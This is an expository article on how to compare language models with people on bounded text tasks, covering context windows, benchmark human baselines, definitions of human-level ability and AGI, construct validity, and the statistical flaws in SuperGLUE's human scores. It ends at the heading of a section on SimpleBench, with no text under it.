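# Language Models and Human Performance on Bounded Text Tasks: Where Models Fall Short and How to Test Claims of Human-Level Ability

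## Bounded text tasks and the idea of human level

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces text in reply. A developer trains it on a very large body of writing, then trains it further to follow instructions and work through problems. At the end of 2026 the best-known examples are Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT series and Google's Gemini. People use them to draft letters, check contracts, translate books, write software and look for mathematical proofs, which raises the question of whether they do these jobs as well as a person would.

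The general question is nearly impossible to answer, since human work ranges from spelling a word to managing a hospital. It becomes manageable for tasks where everything the worker needs is in the text. A bounded text task is one whose instructions, material and answer are all text and all fit within what a model can process at once. That limit depends on how the model handles text. Researchers can give such a task to a model and a person in the same form and mark both answers by the same rule.

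### Tokens and the context window

Before a model can work on a text, software splits the text into tokens. A token may be a single character such as "z" or a whole word such as "cat", and long words are split into several tokens. Google estimates that a token for its Gemini models is about four characters, and that 100 tokens make roughly 60 to 80 English words. A model's vocabulary is the full set of tokens it can use.

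The model then generates text one token at a time. It uses all the text so far to compute a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until the model produces a marker that ends the answer. Current models usually write out intermediate reasoning before the answer, and this reasoning also consists of tokens.

The context window is the maximum number of tokens that a model can process at once. Anthropic's documentation page *Context windows* likens it to working memory and distinguishes it from the model's training data. The developer's standing instructions, the user's messages, any documents, tool results, the model's reasoning and its answer all take up room in the window. If the input alone is too long, Anthropic's service rejects the request. If the answer reaches the limit, it stops, even mid-sentence.

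Context windows have grown fast. GPT-4 passed 32,000 tokens in 2023, according to *The million token models* in the newsletter AI Central. GPT-5.2, OpenAI's flagship of late 2025, had a window of 400,000, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.2 ‘Garlic’ with 400K Context Window for Enterprise Coding*. By early 2026 several leading models offered a million, which is now the usual size for top models. All of the current Claude models in Anthropic's *Models overview* have a window of this size. OpenAI's documentation page *GPT-6 Astra* lists 1,050,000 tokens, of which at most 922,000 can be input and 128,000 output. AI Toolbox (2026), a third-party reference site, gives 1,048,576 for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon.

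By Google's conversion rate, a million tokens is 600,000 to 800,000 English words. Even the lower figure is longer than *War and Peace* in translation. Smaller context windows remain common among models that anyone can download and run. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B*, for example, has a window of up to 256,000 tokens. Meta advertises a window of ten million tokens for Llama 4 Scout, though AI Central reports that the model's recall gets worse past one million.

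The size of the context window depends on the product as well as the model. Claude Fable 5 has a window of a million tokens when a programmer calls it directly, but 500,000 in the chat application, according to Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?*. Chat applications may also drop the oldest text as a conversation grows, so a tester who pastes in a long document and then asks forty questions may be questioning a model that no longer has the first pages. Even when the text fits in the window, the model may use it poorly. Anthropic warns that accuracy and recall decline as the token count rises, an effect developers call context rot.

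### Where the boundary runs

Four limits define a bounded text task: the length of the input, the length of the output, the time allowed and the permitted tools.

The input limit is the simplest. The instructions and material must fit in the context window with enough room left for the reasoning and the answer. The output limit is lower and easier to overlook. A current Claude or GPT model can produce up to 128,000 tokens in one answer, which is roughly 77,000 to 102,000 English words, or about the length of a novel. For Claude, that limit also includes the reasoning. A model with a million-token window can therefore easily take in a 200,000-word book, but it can't return a complete translation in one answer.

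A person's time on a task is measured in minutes, while a model's allowance is set in tokens or by a setting that governs how much it reasons before it answers. OpenAI offers five such settings for GPT-6 Astra, from "low" to "max". Minutes can't be converted into tokens or settings, so a description of the task has to state both limits. Long texts also become impractical for people well before they exceed a model's context window. At an ordinary reading speed of 250 words a minute, a person would need between 40 and 53 hours to read a full million-token window, before writing a word in reply. A task of that size is technically bounded, but few researchers could pay enough people to attempt it.

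Tools are the last limit, and they can change the task itself. OpenAI's list for GPT-6 Astra includes web search, file search and a facility for running code. Running code makes long multiplication trivial, and with web search the material is no longer a fixed text. Tools reach the model through a harness, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines as the code that wraps around a model and controls each call to it. A task that allows tools can still be bounded, provided that what they return fits in the context window along with everything else. The person in the comparison then needs equivalent tools, such as a calculator or a search engine.

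Some ordinary work falls well inside these limits. One example is checking whether a 30,000-word commercial lease lets the tenant sublet part of the building without the landlord's consent. The lease comes to between 37,500 and 50,000 tokens, at most a twentieth of a large context window, and the answer is a paragraph with a clause number. Translating a chapter of a novel requires far more output, because the translation is about as long as the original, but a chapter is still short enough to fit within the limits.

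A written puzzle is at the other extreme of length, with a few lines of text and a one-word answer. *The Shared Word* (2026) uses Dutch puzzles of this kind, in which the solver has to find a word that fits several clues together. Though short, such a puzzle takes time to solve. The human solver left the line empty when no good answer could be found. Models that gave no answer had mostly kept returning to the same candidates until they ran out of tokens.

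Learning a job over months is not a bounded text task. Someone who joins an insurance office reads the manual in the first week, but after six months knows a great deal that isn't in it, such as which brokers send incomplete forms, what the supervisor will query, and which rule everyone ignores. Much of this was never written down. A model acquires most of its knowledge in training, before anyone in that office has used it. Van Duijn and colleagues note that models now also do a growing share of their learning at the time of use, from the text they are given. Such learning normally lasts only as long as that text remains in the context window, unless somebody retrains the model or the harness saves notes and supplies them again later.

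A project whose records exceed the model's context window is also not a bounded text task. The drawings, contracts, correspondence and minutes for a new railway station, for example, would not fit in the window of any model now on sale. A model can still work on such a project, but only if the harness selects what the model processes at each step or makes room by compaction, which replaces earlier text with a summary.

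Language models may still be able to do tasks that fall outside this boundary. According to Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2*, the model can work on loosely specified engineering projects for days and coordinate more than a thousand subagents, which are further model instances that each do part of the job. But failures on such projects are hard to interpret, because an outsider who sees only the failed project cannot tell whether the model reasoned badly about the text it had or never received the text it needed.

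Bounded tasks are useful mainly because they let us measure skill at a task separately from memory across weeks. If a model misreads clause 14 of a lease when the whole lease is in its context window, it has failed at reading contracts, and missing records can't explain the error.

The boundary also makes a fair test feasible. A researcher can give a lawyer and a model the same lease, question and marking scheme, so that both work from the same text. The researcher could not do this for six months of work in an insurance office. The comparison is still only partly equal, because the lawyer also draws on years of practice and the model on its training, but using the same text removes one large source of doubt about why their scores differ.

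Much of what makes an experienced employee valuable falls outside bounded text tasks, so a model could match people on every such task in a profession and still be a poor replacement for anyone who practises it. What counts as bounded also changes as context windows grow. A 500-page book, about 200,000 tokens by Anthropic's estimate, was far too long for GPT-4's window in 2023 but takes up a fifth of a typical large window today. Anyone making a claim about bounded tasks therefore has to state which window size they assume.

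### Benchmarks and human baselines

Researchers usually measure models on such tasks with a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. MMLU, for instance, is a large set of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and a model's score is the percentage it gets right. Because the questions stay the same, researchers can compare this year's models with last year's.

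A score of 84% is hard to compare with human performance without a human baseline, which is the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same tasks. The questions might be ones that any schoolchild could answer, or ones that most professors would get wrong. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey from the university's institute for human-centred AI, uses baselines to put very different benchmarks on one scale. It expresses the best model's score each year as a percentage of the human one. If people average 80% on a test and the best model gets 84%, the model's score is 105% of the human one.

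On that scale, the leading models now meet or exceed the human baseline on MMLU and on SuperGLUE, an older test of English comprehension. They have reached or come close to it on GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions, and on problems from the AIME, an American school mathematics competition.

How much a figure like 105% means depends on who the people were. Specialists in property law, first-year law students and volunteers from the internet would give three human baselines for the question about the lease, perhaps far apart. A model could score above two of them and below the third. Pay, time limits and access to reference books also affect the baseline.

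Stanford HAI describes a review that found invalid questions in all nine benchmarks it examined. When the official answer to a question is wrong, a correct response loses marks. Benchmarks can also saturate, meaning that scores become so high that the test no longer separates one model from another. Some tests that their designers expected to last for years have saturated within months.

### Uneven ability

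A language model's performance on hard questions is an unreliable guide to its performance on easy ones. For people it is a fair guide, so an examiner who has watched a candidate solve a differential equation does not then check whether the candidate can count.

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had developed with Claude. The hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers, was among the most famous unsolved problems in mathematics. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge steered the work towards a promising approach, and Claude then made technical advances beyond his own expertise. He published the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step of an argument. Within a day two organisations from the Lean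 community had certified it as correct, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

The finished proof runs to 17 million lines. Even at one token per line, it would exceed a million-token context window many times over, so it is not a bounded text task. Models have also done remarkable mathematics on bounded tasks. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, where the problems fill about a page and contestants have four and a half hours for each paper, Google's Gemini Deep Think reached the gold-medal standard within the time limit, working in ordinary language.

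The Stanford HAI chapter that records that medal also reports that the best model on a test of reading analogue clocks was right 50.1% of the time, against 90.1% for people. Poor vision might explain this result, since clock faces are pictures, but it does not explain every failure. In *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026), late-2026 models still sometimes failed elementary questions, mostly but not only those with images.

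Researchers call this unevenness the jagged frontier. The frontier is the boundary around the tasks a model can do, and it is jagged because it excludes some tasks that people find trivial and includes others that almost nobody can do. We can safely assume that a person who can write a proof can also follow a one-line instruction, but for a model that ability has to be tested separately.

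## How to state a claim of human-level ability

Because models are so uneven and human baselines vary so much, "human-level" says little by itself.

GPT-4's result on the Uniform Bar Exam, a licensing exam for American lawyers, shows how much a percentile can depend on the comparison group, even when the model's answers stay the same. OpenAI reported a score around the 90th percentile, meaning better than about 90% of candidates. *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (Martínez, 2024) found that this figure relied on February sittings in Illinois, where many candidates had already failed in July. Compared with people who sat a July exam, GPT-4 was at the 69th percentile overall and around the 48th on the essays, according to Tech Brew (2024). Compared with first-time candidates, it was at the 62nd overall and the 42nd on the essays, according to the abstract quoted in Boing Boing's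 *ChatGPT not that great at bar exam after all* (2024).

### What a complete claim contains

The bar exam claim at least named a test. A claim that others can check has to name quite a lot more:

- the domain, and how the tester draws tasks from it
- the reference population, meaning the people that the claim compares the model with, and the percentile within that group
- the time and tools that each side gets
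- the model version and the elicitation, which is the effort made to get the model's best performance through prompts, examples, reasoning time and tools
- the score, the margin and the date

Take the vague claim "AI answers contract questions as well as a lawyer". A complete version, for an imaginary Model X, might run:

> The domain is questions that tenants of English commercial property sent to 40 law firms in 2025 about leases of at most 30,000 words whose text settles the answer. On a random sample of these questions, Model X's accuracy is no more than 3 percentage points below that of the median solicitor with three to eight years' experience of commercial property. Model X is the version of 1 October 2026. It runs at its highest reasoning setting, with a prompt published in advance, no tools and one attempt per question. Each solicitor has three hours per question, a searchable copy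 of the lease and no other reference material. Two examiners mark each answer right or wrong. Testing took place in November 2026.

This claim is long, but changing almost any part of it could change the result. For example, a 30,000-word lease takes about two hours to read, so a 45-minute limit would force the solicitors to search the lease instead of reading it. A model might then win only because it had processed the whole text. The margin is the largest shortfall the model can have without counting as worse than the solicitors, and the tester should set it before seeing any results.

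The tools a system can use also affect what a test measures. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a testing framework from Google DeepMind, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) point out that a history quiz no longer measures memory once the system can search the internet. They still favor testing the whole system, including its built-in tools, because developers often don't disclose the components and the model alone may behave differently from the product. One drawback is that a better harness makes the same model look more intelligent, much as a calculator would make a person look more intelligent.

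The way a model is prompted can change a result just as much. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, rated the image generator DALL-E 2 as expert in principle but perhaps only competent in practice, since most users couldn't write the prompts that produced its best images. Either rating could be right, so a claim of human-level ability has to specify whether it assumes skilled or ordinary users. A poor score under a single prompt is also weak evidence that a model lacks the ability.

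### Average claims and every-task claims

Even the long claim about Model X gives one figure for all lease questions together, and that figure can hide a serious weakness. Let t stand for a type of task, w(t) for its share of the domain, p_M(t) for the model's score on it and p_H(t) for the human score, here the solicitors' mean. The average claim compares the two means over the whole domain:

Σ w(t) · p_M(t) ≥ Σ w(t) · p_H(t)

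The every-task claim makes a separate comparison for each type, with a margin δ:

p_M(t) ≥ p_H(t) − δ for every task type t

The invented scores below satisfy the average claim and fail the every-task claim.

| Type of question | Share of questions | Model | Solicitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the clause that governs a point | 50% | 98% | 90% |
| Following a defined term through the lease | 25% | 92% | 84% |
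| Working out a notice date | 15% | 88% | 80% |
| Recognising that the lease does not cover the point | 10% | 60% | 90% |
| Mean over all questions | 100% | 91.2% | 87.0% |

Overall, the model is 4.2 points ahead of people. On the fourth type of question, where the lease has no clause on the point, it scores 60% and would give tenants a wrong answer four times in ten. With a margin of 3 points, it would need 87%.

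The average also depends on the mix of questions. Suppose half-empty leases are common at some firm, so the fourth type rises to 30% of questions and the first falls to 30%. The solicitors' mean stays at 87.0%, while the model's drops to 83.6%. The model's average is now lower than the solicitors', although its score on each type of question is unchanged. So a claim of human-level ability has to include how the tester draws tasks.

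*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) offers positions in between, using a family of averages in which one exponent controls how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. An exponent of 1 gives the ordinary mean, 0 the geometric mean and −1 the harmonic mean, which low scores pull down more strongly. As the exponent falls towards minus infinity, the average approaches the lowest score. For the ratio of model to solicitor in each row of the table, weighted by share, the ordinary, geometric and harmonic means are 1.05, 1.04 and 1.03, and the minimum is 0.67. Even the harmonic mean, which the paper calls strongly non-compensatory, puts this model ahead, because the weak spot affects only a tenth of the questions. The minimum exposes the weak spot but, as the paper notes, an overall score based on it improves only when the worst domain does.

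An every-task claim also depends on how finely the tester divides the domain. If "lease questions" is a single type, the claim reduces to the average claim with a margin, but if every question is its own type, one unlucky answer refutes it. The tester should use types that matter to users, as the four rows above might to a tenant, and has to choose them in advance, because choosing them after seeing the errors can make nearly any model fail.

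### Which humans?

People often say that a model can, or can't, do "whatever a human can do", but the phrase can mean three different things. It can mean matching one person on every task. If that person is a solicitor who is excellent at leases, fair at word puzzles and unable to read Dutch, a model could match her without being able to translate Dutch. It can mean matching the median person on each task, which sets a standard near zero for translating Dutch, since most people don't know the language, and a low standard for leases. Or it can mean matching the best specialist on each task, in which case the model has to equal a leading property lawyer, a champion puzzle solver and a first-rate literary translator, which no one person does.

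The AI researcher Richard Ngo (2023) drew a related distinction in *Clarifying and predicting AGI*. He predicted that models would beat any human at writing practical plans, by which he meant any one person across many domains. For example, a model's business plans for all the companies that the consultancy McKinsey had advised would be better on average than any individual's, though a shipping expert could still beat the model on shipping.

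A system that scores at the median on each of several abilities matches fewer than half of people on all of them at once. Burnell and colleagues propose testing systems on ten mental faculties, including memory, reasoning and social cognition, and placing each result within the distribution of human scores. They describe a system above the median on all ten as matching at least 50% of the sample. That is true of each faculty separately, but a system exactly at the median on all ten matches, across the full set, only people who are at or below the median on every one. If the faculties were unrelated, this would be one person in 1,024. Abilities tend to go together in people, so the true share is larger, but it is still below half.

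For a more demanding comparison, Burnell and colleagues use the 99th percentile on every faculty. They considered requiring the highest score in the sample, which would be closer to "the best specialist on each task", but the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify. They would use a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. That sample suits general faculties but would be a poor choice for testing advice on leases, because most of these adults have never given any. Ngo makes the same objection to comparing models with laypeople at programming or chess, where laypeople have too little experience for "better than most humans" to mean much.

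### Time limits and percentile levels

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a loose term for a system at least as capable as people at most tasks. Ngo adds a time limit, calling a system a t-AGI if it beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t. A one-second AGI would have to recognise objects and judge whether sentences are grammatical. A one-minute AGI would have to answer questions about short passages, and a one-hour AGI would have to handle exams, short articles and most tasks in office jobs, including legal opinions. The tasks for a one-month AGI include writing an operating system, and those for a one-year AGI include basically everything. In 2023 Ngo thought existing systems were one-second AGIs and close to one-minute ones.

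The definition is useful for bounded text tasks because it makes the human time limit part of the claim and replaces one distant threshold with a series of thresholds that a tester could check in order. It puts no limit on the model's time or computing power, on the reasoning that a model that can do a task at all can usually do it with little of either. Someone deciding whether to buy the model would still want a limit stated.

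One commenter objected that an expert's one-second answer may draw on decades of work. For example, the physicist Ed Witten could give snap answers about string theory that no model of the time could match. Ngo replied that a task requiring a month of original research should count as a one-month task, and that it is unfair to pick questions from what an expert has been studying. This reply works for research, but it doesn't address professional questions, where clients are paying for years of experience. Another commenter noted that people can take more than a year to learn a field from scratch, so a one-year AGI wouldn't necessarily cover everything.

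Tasks that take people the same amount of time can also differ greatly in difficulty for models. The first commenter expected models to summarise a 10,000-page book long before they could do a month of original engineering, though both might take a person a month. Ngo agreed that models wouldn't master all such tasks at once, but expected them to do so closer together than one would otherwise think. This problem is especially serious for text tasks, because a long document takes people hours just to read. And since the definition uses "most" twice, a system could meet it while doing worse than every expert on a large minority of tasks.

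Morris and colleagues use percentiles instead. Level 1, "Emerging", means equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person. "Competent" means at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "Expert" the 90th and "Exceptional", formerly called "Virtuoso", the 99th. "Superhuman" means better than everyone. The levels apply to narrow systems, which do a clearly defined task or set of tasks, and general ones. In September 2023 Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT as Emerging AGI, though it was already Competent at short essays and simple programming.

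The best part of this scheme is its use of skilled adults as the comparison group. Morris and colleagues would compare a model's English writing only with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English. By the same logic, they would compare its answers to lease questions with those of people who advise on leases. "Competent at lease questions" is therefore a usable shorthand if the claim also states the time limits and tools. They leave open whether the people in the comparison should have AI tools, but they suggest that for self-driving cars the informative comparison may be a driver with modern safety aids.

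The general column is much vaguer. To reach a level, a system needs the required percentile on "most" cognitive tasks, but the framework doesn't specify which tasks or what proportion. Morris and colleagues expect the proportion to be very high but probably below 100%. Yet they also hold that finding tasks that people can typically do and the system can't is enough to show that the system hasn't reached a level. These two rules conflict in the same way as the average claim and the every-task claim. A model that passes 97% of the tasks reaches the level under the first rule but may fail to reach it under the second.

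The split between narrow and general also leaves little room for domains in between. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised this split and proposed five levels of generality, which they set out in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025). Intermediate levels would help describe a domain such as all text-based work in commercial law, which is far wider than one task but far narrower than everything people can think about.

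### A scale based on the world population

Percentiles of skilled adults don't allow comparisons between domains, because each domain has its own group of people. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, try to solve this by measuring everything against the whole world population. They give a test question the level

L = −log_B(p)

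where p is the proportion of all living people who would answer it correctly and B is the base of the scale. With a base of 10, a question that one person in ten can answer has level 1, and one that one person in a thousand can answer has level 3. Each step up makes success ten times rarer.

One of their examples comes from PISA, an international survey of 15-year-olds. The question gives a formula that links the number of steps a man takes per minute to the length of his pace, and asks for the walking speed of a man whose pace is 0.80 metres. Only 19% of the students got it right, which gives a level of 0.72 for that group. But the scale is based on the success rate of everyone alive, including adults who have forgotten their algebra and children who have never learned it, and nobody has tested them. So the researchers describe the students and the question to a language model and ask it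 to estimate the world's success rate. An estimate of 8% would give a level of 1.10, and 12% would give 0.92.

The other questions come from TIMSS, which tests schoolchildren in mathematics and science; ICAR, a set of public reasoning tests; a two-minute reasoning test from the UK Biobank health study; and ReliabilityBench, a set of questions made to evaluate language models. Romero and colleagues kept only questions that work as plain text. A language model then used published rubrics to rate each question's demands on 18 dimensions, such as logical reasoning, attention and knowledge of the natural sciences.

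The original rubrics assumed a base of 10 for every dimension. When the researchers fitted the base separately for each dimension, they got about 32 for volume, which reflects how long a task takes to read and complete, and about 1.6 for comprehension. Going from level 1 to level 5 makes success about a million times rarer on the volume scale, but less than seven times rarer on the comprehension scale. Before this correction, "level 4" on one scale was barely comparable to "level 4" on another. t-AGI also mixes a task's length with its difficulty, which treating volume as a separate dimension avoids.

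The extrapolation is the weak point. To test it, Romero and colleagues gave language models the results of one subgroup, such as a single country, and asked them to predict the results of everyone who took the test. The predictions were very good on ICAR, where their correlations with the true success rates were above 0.92. On TIMSS the correlations were between about 0.5 and 0.7. The subgroups' unadjusted TIMSS results had an average correlation of 0.83 with the full results, so the language models mostly made the ranking of questions worse. The correlation was about 0.59 for a cluster of countries that included the United States, England and Australia, and about 0.02 for one that included Singapore, Finland, Egypt and Indonesia.

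Extrapolating to the world population goes further than any of these checks tested, because that population includes many people unlike anyone in the data. Romero and colleagues treat the TIMSS result as a problem that better models can overcome, and they may be right, but for now the world figures are estimates with an unknown error. The world population is also a low standard, since it includes babies. For lease questions, the level would mainly reflect how few people read English and have legal training. The scales seem most useful for comparing the abilities of a single model, and a claim about professional work still needs a professional reference population.

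### Construct validity

Suppose Model X passes its test. The result covers only questions about leases, but the company will be tempted to call it "legal reasoning". Whether that label is justified depends on the test's construct validity, the degree to which it measures the ability its makers say it measures. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers study things such as personality that they can't observe directly.

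In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. The paper distinguishes the phenomenon a benchmark is meant to measure from the task and scoring rule used to measure it. In GSM8K, for example, the phenomenon is multi-step reasoning, the task is school word problems, and the scoring rule is an exact match with the right answer. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K generally valid for school mathematics but are more doubtful of its use as evidence of general logical reasoning.

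The difference between a benchmark's task and the ability it is meant to measure can be easy to miss. The AIME competition bans calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model's AIME score would not predict how well the model handles large numbers. Likewise, a benchmark that requires answers in a strict format partly tests whether the model can follow that format.

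Of the benchmarks in the review, 78.2% defined what they measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% offered evidence of construct validity, 32.4% compared models with a human baseline, and 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty. The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain because two reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately. Still, the benchmark behind a claim of human-level reasoning probably has no human baseline of its own.

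To measure construct validity, Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, requires two patterns in the scores of many models. Scores on tests of the same ability should rise and fall together (convergent validity), and they should do so more closely than scores on tests of different abilities (discriminant validity). If scores on one mathematics benchmark follow scores on a geography quiz as closely as they follow scores on another mathematics benchmark, there is no evidence of a separate mathematical ability.

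Larger models do better at nearly everything, which makes it hard to identify specific abilities from test scores. In an earlier study that Kearns describes, a single general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variation in scores, and he suspected that such factors largely reflect model size. In his own statistical model, size influences a set of underlying abilities, which in turn influence the scores, with an error term for the quirks of each test. He fitted it to the results of 4,395 openly available models on 19 sets of questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult puzzles and language tasks. It fitted better than the standard psychological method on measures that penalise complexity, and the general factor disappeared. It also predicted scores on unseen tests better than a method based on size trends.

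The leaderboard behind these results closed in March 2025 and used only multiple-choice questions, so the particular abilities that Kearns found may not carry over to current models or to written advice, though the method could. A company that wanted to claim "contract reading" for Model X would need tests on employment contracts and loan agreements as well as leases. It would also need to show that, among models of similar size, scores on these tests correlate more strongly with one another than with scores on a history quiz.

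## Fixed question sets scored against human baselines

Researchers most often compare a model with people by measuring its benchmark score against a human baseline. Testing another model costs less than recruiting more people, so they may compare years of new models with the same human score.

The human score is usually less reliable than the model's. Developers run each model on every question, often several times, while the human score may come from a few people who each answered a small part of the set once.

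### GLUE and SuperGLUE

GLUE, released in 2018, was a prominent early benchmark of this kind. In each of its nine tasks, a system had to classify a sentence or a pair of sentences. In one, RTE, it had to decide whether one text followed from another. *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) describes how fast the scores rose. The strongest of the older methods scored 63.7, OpenAI's first GPT model 72.8 and Google's BERT 80.2. By early July 2019 the best system had reached 88.4, compared with 87.1 for a group of non-experts.

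The system led people by 1.3 points on average, but it was ahead on only four of the nine tasks. Machines were nearly eight points behind people on RTE, and they scored 90.4% against roughly 96% on a task about what pronouns refer to. Experts also wrote a diagnostic set for GLUE to test particular features of language, such as double negation. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, people scored 0.80 on this set and machines scored 0.42. So in 2019, the claim that machines outperformed people on GLUE was true of the average but not of every task.

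Wang and colleagues concluded that GLUE could no longer measure progress and built SuperGLUE to replace it. They kept the two hardest GLUE tasks and chose six more from about 30 proposals. The tasks had to be beyond the systems of the day but solvable by most college-educated English speakers without specialist knowledge. To check this, the researchers tested a BERT-based system and a group of people on each candidate task, and dropped those that were too easy for the system or too hard for untrained people. This selection partly explains why people started with a lead.

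The questions are short. In one, a passage explains that the Coca-Cola Company bottles Barq's root beer, and the question is whether Barq's is a Pepsi product. In another, the system has to decide whether "board" has the same meaning in "room and board" as in a sentence about nailing boards across windows.

Wang and colleagues expected the remaining gap on RTE to be difficult to close, but within four years the best systems scored higher than people on that task and on most of the others. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023), on natural language understanding (NLU), reports that the human baseline had by then dropped to 8th place on the SuperGLUE leaderboard and 23rd on GLUE's. The table gives the human score on each SuperGLUE task and the highest score among the five leading systems. The last two columns of figures are in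 points.

| Task | What it asks | People | Best system | System's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRC | Which proposed answers about a paragraph are true | 81.8 | 89.6 | +7.8 |
| ReCoRD | Which name is missing from a sentence about a news article | 91.7 | 96.4 | +4.7 |
| BoolQ | A yes-or-no question about a short passage | 89.0 | 92.4 | +3.4 |
| CB | Whether a speaker is committed to a claim | 95.8 | 98.6 | +2.8 |
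| RTE | Whether one text follows from another | 93.6 | 96.0 | +2.4 |
| AX-g | Diagnostic set on pronouns and gender | 99.3 | 100.0 | +0.7 |
| COPA | Which of two causes or effects is likelier | 100.0 | 99.4 | −0.6 |
| WSC | Which noun a pronoun refers to | 100.0 | 98.6 | −1.4 |
| WiC | Whether a word has the same meaning twice | 80.0 | 77.7 | −2.3 |
| AX-b | Diagnostic set on a broad range of language features | 76.6 | 72.9 | −3.7 |

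A single system, Vega v2, beat people on all of the first six tasks but scored −0.4 on AX-b, where 0 is chance. The overall SuperGLUE score averages only the eight main tasks, so this failure did not affect its rank.

### Flaws in the human scores

Declerck and colleagues argue that comparisons like these are unfair to people. Among several faults, they say the most glaring is that people and systems answered different sets of questions. On BoolQ, systems answered all 3,245 test questions and people answered 100, or 3%.

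If those 100 questions were a random sample, as the SuperGLUE team reported, the difference is not biased towards either side. It does make the human score imprecise. The usual measure of this imprecision is the standard error, which is roughly how far a score would typically move if the researchers repeated the study with a new sample. For a proportion p measured on n independent answers, it is

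SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

For BoolQ, the human score p is 0.89 and the sample size n is 100, so the standard error is √(0.89 × 0.11 / 100) = 0.031, or 3.1 points. A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on each side of the score, which here gives 82.9% to 95.1%. If researchers repeated the study many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true value. The best system's score of 92.4% is inside the interval, so the human sample was too small to show that the system was better.

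The same caution applies where people scored higher. On COPA, they answered all 100 of their questions correctly, so the formula gives a standard error of zero. That can't be correct, because a group whose true accuracy was 97% would still get 100 out of 100 about one time in twenty. The system's 99.4% could easily be higher than the human group's true accuracy.

Researchers also combined people's answers in different ways. For BoolQ and five other tasks, they took the majority answer of five workers on each question. For WiC, they scored four people separately and averaged the results, which lay between 79% and 82%. The WiC figure therefore describes a typical person, whereas the BoolQ figure describes a group of five. If five people are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority answer is right 94% of the time. In practice the gain would be smaller,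 because an ambiguous sentence misleads many people at once.

In SQuAD, a reading test based on Wikipedia articles, workers highlighted the shortest piece of text that answered each question. For the first version, the researchers measured human performance by scoring one worker's answer against the others'. If one worker highlighted "in July 1989" and the others highlighted "July 1989", exact matching counted the first answer as wrong. A system trained on thousands of such answers can learn which form workers usually choose, while a person new to the task has to guess. The best systems beat people by 8.3 points on this version, and some of that lead probably comes from the scoring method.

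Pay ranged from $3.60 an hour on ReCoRD to $23.75 an hour for the SuperGLUE team's baselines. SQuAD workers earned $9 an hour, with a suggested pace of five questions in two minutes. Declerck and colleagues suspect that poor pay explains some of the human errors, such as an 18.2% error rate on MultiRC, where each answer is simply true or false. That is plausible, but the pay on MultiRC is unknown, and no one paid a second group more to see whether scores improved.

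Some official answers were wrong. One BoolQ question is whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel. The official answer is yes, although according to the accompanying passage, shower gel is a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo. A careful reader would be marked wrong, but a system may still match the official answer because it can learn accidental patterns in its training data that link the wording of questions to their official answers.

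The leading systems also had far more preparation than the people they were compared with. They trained on each task separately, with 9,427 examples for BoolQ and about 101,000 for ReCoRD, while the workers the SuperGLUE team hired saw 30 examples per task. ChatGPT had no such task-specific training, and in early 2023 it was far behind people on several tasks, scoring 58.0 on COPA, where guessing gives 50, and 64.6 on WiC. So the "superhuman" scores of those years came from systems that could each do one narrow task. General-purpose models passed the SuperGLUE baseline later, but the comparison uses the same flawed human scores.

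Majority voting and screening both raise the human score above what a typical worker would get. The SuperGLUE team admitted workers to the main test only if they had scored at or above the median in training. A system that beats the majority vote of five screened workers has therefore done more than match an ordinary person. Wrong labels, low pay and SQuAD's marking lower the human score. No one has measured how large these effects are, so a lead of two or three points on SuperGLUE is poor evidence for or against human-level ability. The GLUE diagnostic gap, at 0.42 against 0.80, is too large for these faults to explain easily.

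### Standards for human baselines

These problems continued after SuperGLUE. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 115 human baselines from studies of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. They judged existing methods not rigorous or well documented enough to measure differences between people and models reliably. For the review, they developed a framework for baselines from measurement theory and earlier work on AI evaluation, then turned it into a checklist that other researchers can use to plan or report a study.

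The framework covers how researchers design, carry out and report a baseline. SuperGLUE has faults in all three. The choice of 100 questions and the voting rule were part of the design, while pay and training were part of carrying it out. On reporting, Declerck and colleagues found that papers often left out how many people took part, where they came from and what instructions they had.

Poor reporting can do as much damage as poor design. If the majority answer of five workers is right 89% of the time, the workers may each be nearly always right, or they may often disagree. When a paper reports only the 89%, readers can't tell which is true or work out how far a new model's score is from an individual person's.

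### SimpleBench and its nine people

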